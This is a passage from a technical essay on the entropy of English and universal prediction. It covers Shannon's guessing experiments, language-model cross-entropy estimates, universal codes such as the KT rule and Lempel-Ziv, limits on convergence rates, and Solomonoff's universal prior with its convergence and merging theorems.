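If we know a coin's bias, we can calculate its entropy and subtract that from the code length to find the excess. Nobody knows the entropy of English, so we can measure only the sum of the entropy and the excess. If we didn't know the coin's bias, a code length of 0.912 bits per flip could come from a coin with a bias of 70% and a wrong model, or from a coin with a bias of about 67% and a perfect model. A code length is therefore an upper limit on the entropy of the source. To show that a compressor is nearly optimal, we would also need a lower limit.

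No method can guarantee a useful lower limit on entropy for every possible source. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider procedures that compute such a limit from N independent samples. They prove that if a procedure's limit is valid with high confidence whatever the distribution, it will almost never exceed a small multiple of ln N. By their formula, a procedure with 99% confidence and a million samples has at most about a 2% chance of returning a limit above 48 bits per sample. If each sample is a 2,000-character page of English, and English has around one bit per character, the true entropy is about 2,000 bits per sample.

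The proof compares the source with a second source that draws its samples from a long but finite list of pages. If the list has 200 trillion pages, a million draws will almost certainly contain no repeats, so you can't tell from the sample that the list is finite. Yet the second source's entropy is at most 48 bits, and a procedure that is valid for every source has to allow for the possibility that the entropy is that low. Lower bounds on entropy are possible with stronger assumptions about the source. Pseudorandom data pose a related problem, because they look incompressible even though a short program produces them.

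#### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used a person as the predictor. He had earlier estimated the entropy of English at about 2.3 bits per letter, counting only patterns of up to eight letters. To include longer patterns, he relied on a reader's knowledge of words, grammar and clichés. The alphabet had 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, so a text without any regularities would need 4.76 bits per symbol.

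In one trial, the subject guessed each symbol of an unfamiliar passage until the guess was right. Of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 on the first guess, 8 on the second and 3 on the third, and only 8 took more than five guesses. Shannon noted that the list of how many guesses each symbol took contains the same information as the text, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could recover the text from it. The list is an encoding of English in which most of the symbols are 1, and the entropy of the frequencies of these numbers is an upper limit on the entropy of English.

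The lower limit is the smallest entropy consistent with how often the reader's first guess, second guess and each later guess was correct. The entropy is smallest when the possible next letters are always equally likely, so that the reader sometimes faces one certain letter, sometimes an even choice between two, and so on.

In the main experiment, Shannon took 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and varied how much of the preceding text the subject could see. With about 100 letters visible, the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the bounds on the entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon concluded that the entropy was on the order of one bit per letter, meaning that the structure of the language determines roughly three quarters of the text.

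Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error. His upper limit, for example, rose from 2.2 bits with five letters visible to 2.8 with six, then fell to 1.8 with seven, although extra context can't make an ideal reader's task harder. Matt Mahoney recalculated the lower and upper limits for the 100-letter case and got 0.65 and 1.24 bits from the raw counts, or 0.68 and 1.43 after smoothing them. The lower limit also assumes an ideal guesser, and Shannon's subject was not ideal. His rough calculations suggested that the gap between the true entropy and an ideal guesser's lower limit was large enough to make up for this.

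More subjects and longer passages would reduce the sampling error but would not close the gap between the limits. Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, point out that neither limit converges to the true entropy except for degenerate sources, because you can't tell from the order of a person's guesses how confident they were. Instead, they had subjects bet on the next symbol at odds of 27 for 1. Someone who divides all their money among the 27 symbols in effect assigns a probability to each, and their log loss can be calculated from the growth of their capital. Betting keeps the information that the guessing method loses, but the result is still a code length, so it exceeds the entropy by an amount that depends on how wrong the bettor's probabilities are.

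The gap between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter is large compared with the errors that matter here. If the true entropy is 1.3, a model that needs 1.3 bits per letter has exactly the right next-letter probabilities. If the true entropy is 0.6, the same model uses 0.7 bits per letter more than necessary, and Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that its probabilities are off by at most 0.49 on average.

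#### Language models as the guesser

Language models output explicit probabilities, so researchers can now repeat Shannon's experiment on far more text. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories from Reddit and measured a cross-entropy of 2.56 nats, or 3.69 bits, per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, within Shannon's range.

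They also tried to explain the figure without using next-token predictions. A language model split each story into a few coherent parts, each part into smaller ones, and so on down to single words. The sizes of the parts roughly matched those from a random process that splits text into at most four pieces at each step, and this process has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token. The agreement is striking, but it doesn't establish a lower limit, because the calculation treats all ways of dividing a passage as equally likely and the result depends on the number of pieces.

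Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, asked whether the code length per character levels off as a model sees more of the preceding text. They tested four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on text from the web. Shannon had thought the leveling off happened at around 100 letters. At 100 characters, the models' code lengths were within his bounds, but they were still falling slowly at around 10,000. For poems, they did seem to approach a plateau. If the decline for web text continued indefinitely, its entropy per character could be zero, as some researchers have conjectured, and every compressor with a positive code length per character would be above that limit.

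Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. They may all have come close to the true distribution, but models with similar designs and training data could also share the same errors. For three of the models, the average uncertainty in their predictions also closely matched the average number of bits they used to encode the text. Scheibner and colleagues note that very accurate models would show this match, but that less accurate ones might too. For example, a predictor that always gives heads a 50% chance has an expected code length of one bit per flip. It uses exactly one bit per flip on the alternating source HTHTHT, even though that source's entropy rate is zero.

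Larger models have reached lower figures. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3 on excerpts from the Pile, a public collection of text. These figures are below Shannon's lower limit but don't contradict it, since his limit was for a single book and about 100 letters of context. A model may also have been trained on the public text used to test it, in which case its code is not independent of that text and the code length need not be an upper limit on the entropy. Scheibner and colleagues included dated BBC news articles among their texts partly to test models on writing published after the models were trained.

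Badger and Neligeorge consider it computationally infeasible at present to estimate the entropy of English accurately with ordinary language models. They add a second network that reads the entire passage, including the part the predictor hasn't reached, and passes the predictor a short summary. They then add the number of bits in the summary to the predictor's remaining loss. For the same amount of training, this design compressed better than an ordinary model. The total is the length of a description of the text, so it can lower the upper bound on the entropy of English, but it can't show how much further the bound could fall.

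## Can a compressor learn a source it was not told about?

A code built for the 70% coin wastes no bits on that coin, but it wastes 0.489 bits per flip on a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. More data doesn't reduce the waste per flip, because the code's model is fixed. Someone who doesn't know the source's probabilities can instead use a compressor that starts with a class of possible sources, such as coins of every bias, and adjusts its model as it reads the data.

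The redundancy of a code is its expected code length minus the entropy of the source, which is the KL divergence for the whole string. A code is universal for a class of sources if its redundancy per symbol tends to zero for every source in the class. In *Universal Prediction*, Merhav and Feder (1998) similarly define a universal predictor as one that does nearly as well as a predictor built for the source, despite being designed without knowledge of which source that is.

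### The unknown coin

Laplace's rule, which adds one to each count, is universal for coins. To prove this, let N be the number of strings of n flips that contain exactly h heads. Laplace's rule gives each of these strings probability 1/((n + 1) × N). A coin with a fixed bias gives them all the same probability, which can't exceed 1/N because the N probabilities sum to at most one. So even the bias that fits the string best in hindsight saves at most log₂(n + 1) bits compared with Laplace's rule. That is about 10 bits for a thousand flips and 20 for a million.

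The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, or KT rule, halves this worst case. It adds one half to each count instead of one, so that heads gets

(h + 1/2)/(n + 1)

Ryabko (2008), in *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series*, works through a string of five symbols that we can write as HTHTH. The rule gives the first H a probability of 1/2. After one head, it gives T a probability of (1/2)/2, or 1/4. The next three flips get 1/2, 3/8 and 1/2. Multiplying these gives the whole string a probability of 3/256, which corresponds to a code length of 6.42 bits. The best-fitting coin, which lands heads 60% of the time, would need 4.85 bits. For the sixth flip, the rule gives heads a probability of 7/12.

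Laplace's rule needs only 5.91 bits for this string, so the KT rule is not better on every string. Both rules amount to averaging over coins of every bias. Laplace's rule gives all biases equal weight, while the KT rule gives more weight to those near 0 and 1, where Laplace's rule does worst. For a thousand heads in a row, Laplace's rule needs 10 bits and the KT rule needs 5.8.

*Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* states the general guarantee. *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* (2008) gives a bound for an alphabet of any finite size, which for a coin is

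excess over the best-fitting bias ≤ ½ log₂ n + 1

This bound holds for every string, and the true bias can't fit a string better than the best-fitting bias, so the bound also limits the redundancy. It is about 6 bits for a thousand flips and 11 for a million. A million flips of the 70% coin have an entropy of about 881,000 bits, so not knowing the bias adds at most about a thousandth of one percent to the average compressed length.

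### What each parameter costs

No code can do much better for all coins at once. Krichevsky proved that every predictor has some coin on which its redundancy is at least half of log₂ n, give or take a constant. Jorma Rissanen, one of the developers of arithmetic coding, generalized this to smooth classes of sources with k free parameters, meaning k numbers that have to be learned from the data. Under mild conditions, the best achievable redundancy is about

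(k/2) × log₂ n

The factor of ½ comes from how precisely the data can determine a parameter. After n flips, the observed share of heads typically differs from the true bias by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The data can therefore distinguish roughly √n different biases, and specifying one of them takes about ½ log₂ n bits.

Some exceptions are unavoidable, since the code built for the 70% coin has no redundancy on that coin. Rissanen proved that they are rare. For any fixed percentage, the share of the parameter space where a code beats the formula by more than that percentage shrinks to zero as n grows.

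By this formula, the number of bits needed to learn a source grows quickly as the class gets richer. Suppose each character of English, in Shannon's alphabet of 27 symbols, depended only on the three before it. There are 27³ = 19,683 possible contexts, with 26 free probabilities in each, which makes 511,758 parameters. For a billion characters, learning them would take 7.65 million bits, less than 0.008 bits per character. With five characters of context there are 373 million parameters, and the formula gives 5.6 bits per character, more than the 4.76 bits needed with no model at all. The formula assumes plenty of data for every parameter, so it doesn't apply here, but a billion characters are clearly too few to learn so many probabilities separately.

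### From low redundancy to correct predictions

By the chain rule, a code's redundancy is the sum of the expected KL divergences of its next-symbol predictions from the true probabilities. If the redundancy after a million coin flips is at most 11 bits, then by Pinsker's inequality the average error in the predicted probability of heads is at most about 0.002.

The logarithm comes from adding up the expected divergence at each step. Morvai, Yakowitz and Algoet (1997), in *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series*, note that a forecaster can often make this divergence fall like k/(2t) nats at step t when the source has k parameters. A coin has one parameter, so the sum over n steps is about ½ ln n nats, which is the KT rule's redundancy.

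The errors shrink, but their sum grows without limit, which matters for long forecasts. After a thousand flips, the next ten flips add only about ½ log₂(1,010/1,000), or 0.007 bits, to the redundancy. The next million add about 5 bits, which is too many for Pinsker's inequality to put any useful limit on the forecast's error. This is why the counting predictor went wrong over the next million flips. For an unknown coin, the predictor reaches the second rung of the ladder only when the forecast covers far fewer flips than it has already seen.

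A smaller class gives a stronger result. Suppose the predictor considers only the 99 biases 1%, 2%, ..., 99%, weights them equally at first, and the true bias is one of them. The predictor averages the probabilities these biases give, so it assigns every string at least 1/99 of its true probability. Its redundancy therefore never exceeds log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits, however long the sequence. Because the total is bounded, the redundancy still to come must shrink to zero, so the predictor's probabilities for the entire future approach the true ones.

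*MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) draws the same contrast for squared errors in the predicted probabilities. The expected total error typically grows like ln n when the bias can be any number in a range, but it stays finite when the candidates can be listed one by one and the list includes the true bias. Solomonoff's mixture over all programs uses such a list.

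The condition that the list includes the truth is essential. If the true bias is 70.5%, the closest options for the predictor with 99 candidates are 70% and 71%. After a million flips, that predictor has wasted roughly 80 bits, compared with about 10 for the KT rule, and its waste keeps growing in proportion to the number of flips.

### Sources with memory

In a Markov source of order m, the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the last m symbols, called the context. Coin flips have order 0. Any rule for predicting coin flips can be extended to a two-symbol source of higher order by keeping separate counts for each context. Ryabko illustrates this with a sequence of order 2, which in our notation is HHTHTTHHTTTHTH. The symbols that follow HH are TT, those that follow HT are HTTH, those that follow TH are THT, and those that follow TT are HTH. Each of these four sequences behaves like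 flips of its own coin. After two Ts and no Hs in the context HH, the KT rule gives T a probability of 5/6 the next time HH occurs.

If we don't know the order, we can average over all orders. Ryabko's code gives order 0 a weight of 0.369, order 1 a weight of 0.131, order 2 a weight of 0.069, and so on. The probability it assigns to a string is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the KT rule gives at each order. This sum is at least 0.069 times the order-2 probability, so the averaged code is at most 3.9 bits longer than the order-2 code. For order 8, the difference is at most 6.4 bits. These limits don't grow with the length of the string, so not knowing the order adds far fewer bits than not knowing the parameters.

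Merhav and Feder call this hierarchical universality, meaning that the code covers every order but converges essentially as fast as if the right order were known in advance. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that codes of this kind are also practical, since they are easy to implement and can encode and decode in real time.

Many sources have no finite order. The stationary and ergodic sources form a much larger class. A source is stationary if each pattern has the same probability everywhere in the sequence. It is ergodic if, in addition, it is not a mixture of different stationary sources, one of which is picked at the start and used throughout. For example, picking either the 70% coin or a 30% coin at random and then flipping only that one gives a source that is stationary but not ergodic, because each sequence contains flips of only one coin. In almost every sequence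 from an ergodic source, the frequency of each pattern approaches its true probability as the sequence gets longer.

Ryabko's averaged code reaches the entropy rate of every source in this class. The m-th order entropy is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given only the last m symbols. In the long run, the order-m KT rule needs this many bits per symbol, even if the source's memory is longer than m. The averaged code is longer by at most a constant, so in the long run it needs no more bits per symbol than the KT rule of any fixed order. The m-th order entropy falls to the entropy rate as m grows, so the averaged code's length per symbol must approach the entropy rate too.

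### How Lempel-Ziv does without a model

Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv reached the same limit with a method that never mentions probabilities. Their 1978 algorithm, LZ78, cuts the data into phrases, each the shortest string that is not already on its list of phrases. It cuts the sequence from the last example into

H | HT | HTT | HH | T | TT | HTH

Every phrase is an earlier phrase, or nothing, followed by one new symbol, so the encoder sends the number of the earlier phrase and the new symbol. For example, HTH becomes "phrase 2, then H". The decoder builds the same list as it decodes.

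To see why this approaches the entropy rate, suppose the algorithm has cut n symbols into c phrases. A source with entropy rate h has about 2^(hL) likely strings of length L. Since all the phrases are different, they soon use up the likely short strings and have to become longer. With c phrases, their typical length is the L for which 2^(hL) is about c, so L is about log₂(c)/h. The c phrases together make up the n symbols, so

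n ≈ c × log₂(c)/h, and therefore c × log₂ c ≈ hn

The left side of the second formula is roughly the number of bits the encoder uses for phrase numbers, and the right side is roughly the source's entropy. The extra symbol at the end of each phrase matters less as the phrases get longer. This is only an outline, but the full theorem covers every stationary ergodic source on a finite alphabet.

Because LZ78 is more general than the KT rule, it has a larger overhead. It splits a million flips of the 70% coin into around 60,000 phrases, and its overhead is tens of thousands of bits, compared with about 10 for the KT rule.

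The algorithm also defines a predictor. In *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, Sagan and Weissman (2024) use the part of the current phrase read so far as the context for the next symbol, and count what followed that context in earlier phrases. In the example above, five of the seven phrases begin with H, so the KT rule gives H a probability of 5.5/8, or 0.69, at the start of the next phrase. Sagan and Weissman prove that the log loss per symbol of such predictors approaches the LZ78 code length per symbol on every sequence. In the long run, these predictors do at least as well as any predictor with a finite number of internal states, even if no probabilistic source produced the sequence.

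Morvai and colleagues explain that these predictions get worse towards the end of each phrase, where the algorithm has seen the context only a few times. In the example, it has seen HTT only once, as a complete phrase, so it has never seen what follows HTT within a phrase. The average error still tends to zero for every stationary ergodic source.

### No guaranteed speed

If we know that a source is Markov and know its order, we can calculate how much data a code needs to bring its redundancy per symbol below, say, 0.01 bits, but we can't if we know only that the source is ergodic. Shields (1993), in *Universal redundancy rates do not exist*, proved that no sequence of prefix codes has a rate of convergence that holds for all ergodic sources.

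Suppose a source repeats a fixed block of a billion bits for ever, starting from a random position. This source is stationary and ergodic, with an entropy rate of zero, and a million-bit stretch of its output has an entropy of at most 30 bits, enough to specify the starting position. If we chose the block by flipping a fair coin, no code could average less than a million bits on the stretch across all possible blocks. So for any given code, there is some block on which it needs at least a million bits on average. Lempel-Ziv would begin to benefit from the repetition after a few billion bits, but a longer block would delay this further.

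Shields's own examples had zero entropy, but *Universal redundancy rates for B-processes do not exist* (Shields and Weiss, 1994) showed that the same problem arises for sources with entropy as close to the maximum as we like. B-processes are sources that apply a fixed rule to a stream of independent random symbols, and they include many standard models, such as aperiodic Markov chains. For any sequence of prefix codes and any amount of redundancy that grows more slowly than n, such as n/log₂ n, there is a B-process with such high entropy on which the codes' redundancy is at least that large for infinitely many n. At a billion symbols, n/log₂ n is about 33 million bits.

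These results are compatible with universal codes. For each source in the class, a universal code's redundancy per symbol tends to zero, but how long this takes depends on the source, which we don't know.

### Errors that never stop

Thomas Cover asked whether there is a predictor whose next-symbol probabilities converge to the true ones on almost every sequence from every stationary ergodic source. Bailey proved that no predictor can do this but never published the proof, and Ryabko later sketched a simpler argument. *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz, 1998) gives the argument in full. For any predictor, there is such a source of zeros and ones on which, with probability at least 1/8, the predictor's probabilities are off by at least 1/4 infinitely often.

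Their source has hidden states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. From state 0 it always goes to state 1 and then to state 2. From state 2 onwards, it either moves up by one or returns to state 0, with equal probability. States 0 and 1 output a 0, and every even state from 2 upwards outputs a 1. We choose the outputs of the odd states from 3 upwards to defeat a given predictor. Whatever we choose, the pattern 001 occurs only when the source has just restarted, so an observer who has seen a restart always knows the current state.

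The first time the source reaches state 20, it will next either return to state 0, which outputs a 0, or go on to state 21. If state 21 outputs a 1, the true probability of a 1 is 1/2. If it outputs a 0, the true probability is zero. The predictor has never seen state 21, so it can't determine from the data which is the case. If the predictor gives a 1 a probability of at least 1/4, we let state 21 output a 0. If it gives less, we let state 21 output a 1. Either way, its error is at least 1/4.

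The predictor's forecast at state 20 may depend on the path the source took to get there, but we have to fix the output in advance. We therefore choose whichever output defeats the predictor on the more probable set of paths. The source starts in state 0 with probability 1/4, and the chosen output defeats the predictor on at least half of that probability, which gives the 1/8. The same construction works at states 22, 24 and so on, all of which the source eventually reaches.

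These failures become very rare, because the source is in state 20 only about once in a million steps and in state 40 about once in a trillion. They therefore barely affect the average over time. When Ryabko's averaged code is used as a predictor, its average error tends to zero with probability one for every stationary ergodic source, including those designed to defeat it.

Morvai and colleagues proved a stronger result than convergence on average over time. They average the predictions that a universal code makes from the last symbol, the last two, the last three and so on. For any stationary source on a finite alphabet, the expected error of the averaged prediction tends to zero as the data grow. A large error at any particular late time is therefore unlikely, although large errors may keep occurring indefinitely on a single sequence.

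How much a universal code learns about a source depends on the class the source belongs to. If the code is built from a list of candidates that includes the true source, it recovers the probabilities of the whole future. For Markov sources of finite order, the next-symbol probabilities from Ryabko's code converge to the true ones with probability one. For stationary ergodic sources in general, vanishing redundancy per symbol only makes the next-symbol probabilities correct on average over time, with no bound on how long this takes.

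We cannot tell from the data which of these guarantees applies. Statisticians often obtain definite rates by assuming mixing, which means that distant parts of a sequence are nearly independent. Morvai and colleagues prefer such methods when mixing is known to hold, but report that there is essentially no way to test for it.

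## What does Solomonoff's universal prior guarantee?

The predictor with 99 candidate biases gets the probabilities of the whole future right in the long run if the true bias is on its list. Solomonoff extended the list to every source whose probabilities a program can calculate, and gave more weight to sources with shorter programs. However long the sequence from such a source, the resulting predictor wastes at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the shortest program that calculates the source's probabilities.

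### Programs and their lengths

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. Given enough time, Turing machines can carry out any procedure that a modern computer can. A function is computable if some Turing machine calculates it. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other if its input includes a description of that machine, just as an ordinary computer can run any program.

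The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print x and halt. A million heads in a row have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million flips of a fair coin almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because very few strings have programs much shorter than themselves. The programs form a prefix code, so by Kraft's inequality the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs is at most one. Using a different universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x.

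A probability distribution also has a complexity, K(μ), which is the length of the shortest program that can calculate the probability of any string to any desired precision. For the 70% coin, the program multiplies together a factor of 0.7 for each head and 0.3 for each tail, which takes a few lines of code. K(μ) measures the complexity of the rule, not the data. A fair coin has one of the simplest distributions, but most of the strings it produces are as complex as strings of their length can be.

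### A computer fed with coin flips

Solomonoff's universal prior M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with the string x when its input is a series of fair coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, instead of a chosen program. The machine reads its input and writes its output from left to right, and never changes what it has written. Any particular L-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−L), so strings with short programs are more probable.

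A toy machine with only four kinds of program shows how this works:

| Input begins with | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | a copy of the remaining input, with H for 0 and T for 1 |
| 10 | 1/4 | HHHH… for ever |
| 110 | 1/8 | HTHT… for ever |
| 111 | 1/8 | H, then nothing more |

The output begins with H half the time when the machine copies its input and always otherwise, so M(H) is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, or 3/4. Similarly, M(HH) is 3/8 and M(HT) is 1/4. If the first symbol is H, the next is H with probability 1/2 and T with probability 1/3. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another head is 99.9%. The copying program must read another bit for every head, while the loop that prints heads reads no more input, so the loop soon accounts for nearly all of the probability.

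After the first H, the probabilities of the two possible next symbols add up to only 5/6. The missing 1/6 is the probability that the machine has already printed its last symbol. A universal machine loses probability in the same way, because some of its programs halt and others run forever without printing anything more. M is therefore a semimeasure, a probability assignment whose total can be less than one. We can't remove the programs that stop printing, because no algorithm can identify all of them.

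M can also be defined as a Bayesian mixture:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

Here ν runs over all semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure is semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to each of its values, though we may never know how close an estimate is. M itself is semicomputable. A program can estimate M(x) by trying more and more inputs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−length) to the total whenever it finds a new one that prints x.

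*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes it as well known that the coin-flip prior and the mixture agree up to constant factors. Sterkenburg gives the stronger result that varying the universal machine in one definition produces exactly the same set of functions as varying the weights in the other.

In 1964, Solomonoff proposed several models for prediction, including a mixture over computable measures, which are distributions whose probabilities add up to one. He noted that this mixture is not itself computable. According to Sterkenburg, Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the theory precise in 1970 and 1971 and allowed semimeasures in the mixture. No program can list all the computable measures and nothing else, but a program can list all the semicomputable semimeasures, and a mixture over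 that list is also semicomputable. Levin's class therefore contains its own universal mixture, unlike Solomonoff's class of computable measures.

### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff's main theorem, published in 1978, bounds the total error of M's predictions when the data come from a source with a computable distribution μ. Marcus Hutter's later version of the proof has four steps.

The first step is dominance. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them belongs to μ. So for every string x,

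M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

We can also see this from the coin flips. Suppose we feed fair coin flips to the arithmetic decoder for μ. The flips determine a random point between 0 and 1, and the decoder's output begins with x if the point falls in the interval for x, which has width μ(x). The output therefore has distribution μ. The universal machine's coin-flip input begins with a program for this decoder with probability 2^(−K(μ)), up to a constant factor. With the coin-flip definition, this factor adds a fixed number of bits to K(μ) in the bounds below.

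Second, dominance limits the KL divergence. Since μ(x)/M(x) is at most 2^(K(μ)) for every string x, its natural logarithm is at most K(μ) ln 2. The KL divergence of M from μ is the average of this logarithm over strings drawn from μ, so it is at most K(μ) ln 2 nats, or K(μ) bits, for strings of any length.

Third, by the chain rule, this total is the sum of the expected KL divergences of the next-symbol predictions, so the sum over infinitely many steps is also at most K(μ) ln 2.

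The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, by which the squared error in a predicted probability is at most half the KL divergence at that step. (The probability that M loses does no harm here. Giving it to the other symbol would only lower the KL divergence.) For a source of 0s and 1s, this gives Solomonoff's bound:

expected sum of (M's probability of a 1 − true probability of a 1)² ≤ K(μ) ln 2 / 2

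If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the sum is at most 347. An error of 0.1 or more contributes at least 0.01, so the expected number of such errors in the whole infinite sequence is at most about 34,700. An infinite sum is finite only if its terms shrink to zero, so the errors tend to zero with probability one. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using Solomonoff's method for long sequences of low complexity.

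The bound limits an average over the source's sequences, but the error on a single sequence is very unlikely to exceed the bound by much. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) prove this in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* for another measure of error. This measure is the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities, summed over the possible symbols. The expected total of these errors is at most K(μ) ln 2, and the total exceeds this limit by c or more with probability at most e^(−c/2). For K(μ) = 1,000, the limit is about 693, and the chance that the total is above 713 is less than one in 20,000.

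We can also count wrong guesses. For the 70% coin, the best strategy is to guess heads every time. A predictor that uses M will guess tails only when M gives heads a probability of at most 0.5, which is an error of at least 0.2. With K(μ) = 1,000, the expected number of such steps is at most 347/0.04, or about 8,700. At each of these steps, guessing tails is wrong 70% of the time, while guessing heads would be wrong 30% of the time. Over an infinite number of flips, the predictor should therefore make at most about 3,500 more wrong guesses, in expectation, than someone who knows the bias. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves a general bound of this kind for sources whose probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from one half.

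### When the source is deterministic

The bound is simpler if the source always produces the same sequence, such as the binary digits of π. M assigns the correct sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)). Each time the most probable next symbol under M is wrong, the correct symbol had a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most K(μ) times. If a 1,000-bit program prints the sequence, M makes at most 1,000 wrong predictions, even though it is not given the information that the digits come from π.

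*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also limits how far M's probability for the correct symbol falls short of one. Summed over the whole sequence, this shortfall is at most K(μ) ln 2. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the shortfall at step t is therefore below 1/t except at a vanishing fraction of steps.

At those exceptional steps, the probability M gives to a tail can be much larger. After n heads in a row, M still gives some weight to the program "print n heads, then a tail". This program is short if n has a short description, as 2^40 does, but long if n is a typical number of that size. M therefore gives a tail more probability after exactly 2^40 heads than at most points nearby. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so for any computable formula that tends to zero, the probability M gives to a tail will exceed it at infinitely many steps. Leike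 describes M's convergence as both fast and slow for reasons like this.

The theorem doesn't limit when the errors can occur. A source that produces a trillion fair coin flips and then only heads is hardly more complex than a fair coin, because its program needs only one more number. The bound on its prediction errors is therefore only slightly larger, but some of the errors will come after the trillionth flip. A long run of accurate predictions doesn't show that the errors are over.

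### A bound on every single string

Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives a bound on code lengths:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

This holds for every string x, without averaging over a source, and μ can be any computable distribution, not just the true one. So the total log loss of M exceeds that of any computable predictor μ by at most K(μ) bits, whatever produced the data. Sterkenburg proves the same kind of bound for any mixture. The mixture's regret, meaning its total log loss minus that of one of its candidates, is at most −log₂ of that candidate's initial weight.

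M's guarantee also covers every predictor that learns. On a million coin flips, for example, M's code is longer than that of the best-fitting coin by at most 11 bits, which is the KT rule's own excess, plus the length of a program for the KT rule. The guarantee also covers every method based on Markov sources, the predictors derived from Lempel-Ziv and any language model that fits on the machine, although for a language model K(μ) may include billions of bits for its parameters.

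For example, the archive and decompressor that hold the Hutter Prize record together form a program of about 111 million bytes that prints the whole text. On a universal machine that can run this program directly, the bound means that the code based on M is at most about as long. This requires no assumptions about how people write encyclopedias.

The regret bound holds whatever the source is, so we can't infer anything about the source from it. If every computable predictor does badly on a string, M may do badly too. Sterkenburg notes that we can't even expect M's probabilities to converge to the correct ones on every sequence where some computable predictor's do. The bound compares total losses, so if the other predictor converges so slowly that its total loss is infinite, the bound doesn't prevent M from repeatedly making large errors.

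### The whole future

Solomonoff's theorem covers predictions of the next symbol, the first rung of the ladder. For a computable source, M also reaches the second rung, giving every event in the entire future nearly its true probability. This follows from David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem about merging.

Suppose a predictor gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. Blackwell and Dubins proved that, with probability one, the largest difference between its probability and the true probability for any future event then tends to zero as the data grow. M meets this condition for every computable source μ because it dominates μ, meaning that it gives every event at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability μ gives it.

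We can see why this works by considering a gambler who bets on every symbol, dividing all their money among the possible symbols in proportion to M's probabilities, at odds that are fair under the true distribution μ. After the string x, the gambler has M(x)/μ(x) times the starting capital, with an adjustment because M's probabilities can sum to less than one. Joseph Doob proved that in a fair game, the capital of a gambler who can't go into debt converges with probability one. Here the limit must be positive, because dominance keeps the capital from falling below 2^(−K(μ)) times its starting value. So the capital eventually hardly changes, almost regardless of which symbol comes next. Since the bets follow M and the odds follow μ, this is possible only if M and μ give nearly the same probabilities to the next symbol.

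Leike applies the theorem to the old puzzle of how anyone who has seen finitely many ravens can become confident that all ravens are black. After a million black ravens in a row, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 50% that the next million will all be black. It gives a probability of zero that all later ravens will be black, however many black ravens we have seen. But if the true distribution is computable and produces only black ravens, M's probability that all future ravens are black tends to one as we see more of them.

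Merging doesn't require the source to be stationary or its symbols to be independent. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, considers this important because many real processes can change irreversibly. His examples include the effect of greenhouse gases on the climate, an asteroid impact and a moment's inattention while driving. The guarantees for universal codes for stationary ergodic sources don't cover such processes.

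The theorem gives no rate of convergence for the infinite future, however. If we forecast a fixed number of symbols at a time, say 100, each symbol appears in at most 100 forecasts, so the total expected KL divergence is at most 100 times the bound for single symbols. This bound grows without limit as the forecasts get longer. In a variant of one of Hutter's examples, a predictor gives equal weight to two candidates, one that produces heads forever and another, the true one, that produces a million heads followed by tails forever. The predictor is certain and correct about each of the first million flips, uncertain about the next, and correct about all the rest. But throughout the first million flips, it gives "heads forever" a probability of 50%, when the true probability is zero. We can make this error last as long as we like by replacing a million with a larger number.

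### What the guarantee assumes

Convergence requires a computable source. The source can be random, since only its probabilities have to be computable, not its outcomes. But each program is a finite string, so there are only as many programs as whole numbers, and almost all numbers between 0 and 1 are uncomputable. A coin with an uncomputable bias is not a computable source.

On such a coin, M does not merge with the true distribution. Leike points out that M gives probability zero to the event that the share of heads converges to the true bias, although this event is certain under the true distribution. Ryabko proved that no other predictor can merge with coins of every bias either. M's next-flip predictions still become accurate on average over time, because M's code is at most a constant longer than the KT rule's, and the KT rule's waste per flip tends to zero. For finite data, it hardly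 matters whether the bias is computable, since about ten binary digits of it are enough to encode a million flips almost as well as possible.

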